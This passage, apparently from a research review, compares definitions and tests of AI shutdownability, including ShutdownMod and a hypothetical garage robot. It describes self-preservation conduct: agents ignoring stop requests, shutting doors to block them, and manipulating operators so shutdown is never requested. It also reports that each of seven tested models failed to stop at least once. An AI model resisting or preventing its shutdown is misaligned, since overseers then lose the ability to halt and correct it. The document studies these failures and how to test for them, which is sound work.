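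*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes tests in which a much smaller model had to choose between "keep" and "stop" in invented scenarios. The paper likewise counts "keep" as avoiding shutdown, but not as proof of a self-preservation objective, motive or intention.

### What the garage robot would score

ShutdownMod resembles Carey and Everitt's test for obedience because both set the request from outside. But Biyani and colleagues put the request directly into the model's input, so the model always receives it. The garage robot behind its closed door fails Carey and Everitt's test, but in ShutdownMod it would receive the request, stop and get a full score.

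Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for shutdown would score as fully compliant. Munirathinam's health check has the same gap, since the halt arrives after a fixed number of commands whatever the agent does. Both experiments measure whether an agent ignores a shutdown request, but not whether it would have acted earlier to prevent one.

To test whether agents block shutdown requests, Biyani and colleagues suggest letting agents influence whether and when a request arrives, for example by placing the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment. Such a test would also need a control, because an agent may shut a door that blocks requests just to keep out a draught. Following Hudson's definition, testers could run the agent once where requests work and once where it knows they have no effect. If it shuts the door only where requests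 work, it is probably trying to block them, but if it does so in both cases, it may have another reason, although the owner still can't reach it.

### Many definitions, one reply

A model that stops at every request does what the original garage robot, Holtman's compensated agent, Hudson's transformed agent and the robot in the off-switch game also do. These agents stop for different reasons, and we can't tell from their replies to a single request which reason applies.

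Other tests could distinguish some of these agents. The original robot will give up 2 units to shut the door, while the compensated one won't. The robot in the off-switch game may obey less as it becomes more certain of what its owner wants, so testers could give it more evidence of this before interrupting it. To test Thornley's proposal, they would have to offer the agent the same choice between a short and a long run many times, and a single inserted shutdown request doesn't offer that choice even once. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents to vary their choices in this situation.

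Even a long series of such tests would not distinguish some of the definitions. For example, Harms's robot that serves only its owner's present wishes shuts the door for a gain of 8 units, as the original robot does. To tell the two robots apart, testers would need to change who might have given the first command, or what the robot believes about those people. To test for vigilance as Carey and Everitt define it, testers would also need to know what is good for the principal and what the principal could observe.

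A language model may not fit any of these definitions. It might have learned to act on the latest text that looks like an order, without comparing the value of stopping with that of carrying on. Gemini's responses to the hidden requests are consistent with this. If so, a correction that changes the task might reveal habits that a request to stop doesn't. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests agents on web tasks in which the user adds to, revises or takes back part of the request while the agent is working.

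Carey and Everitt require an agent to shut down with certainty. Each of the seven models in ShutdownMod failed to stop at least once, so none strictly meets that requirement under the conditions tested. The requirement is demanding for a system that picks its words partly at random, since it may have a small probability of carrying on even when it nearly always stops. A designer could accept a low failure rate instead, but would then have to decide how low it must be for the task.
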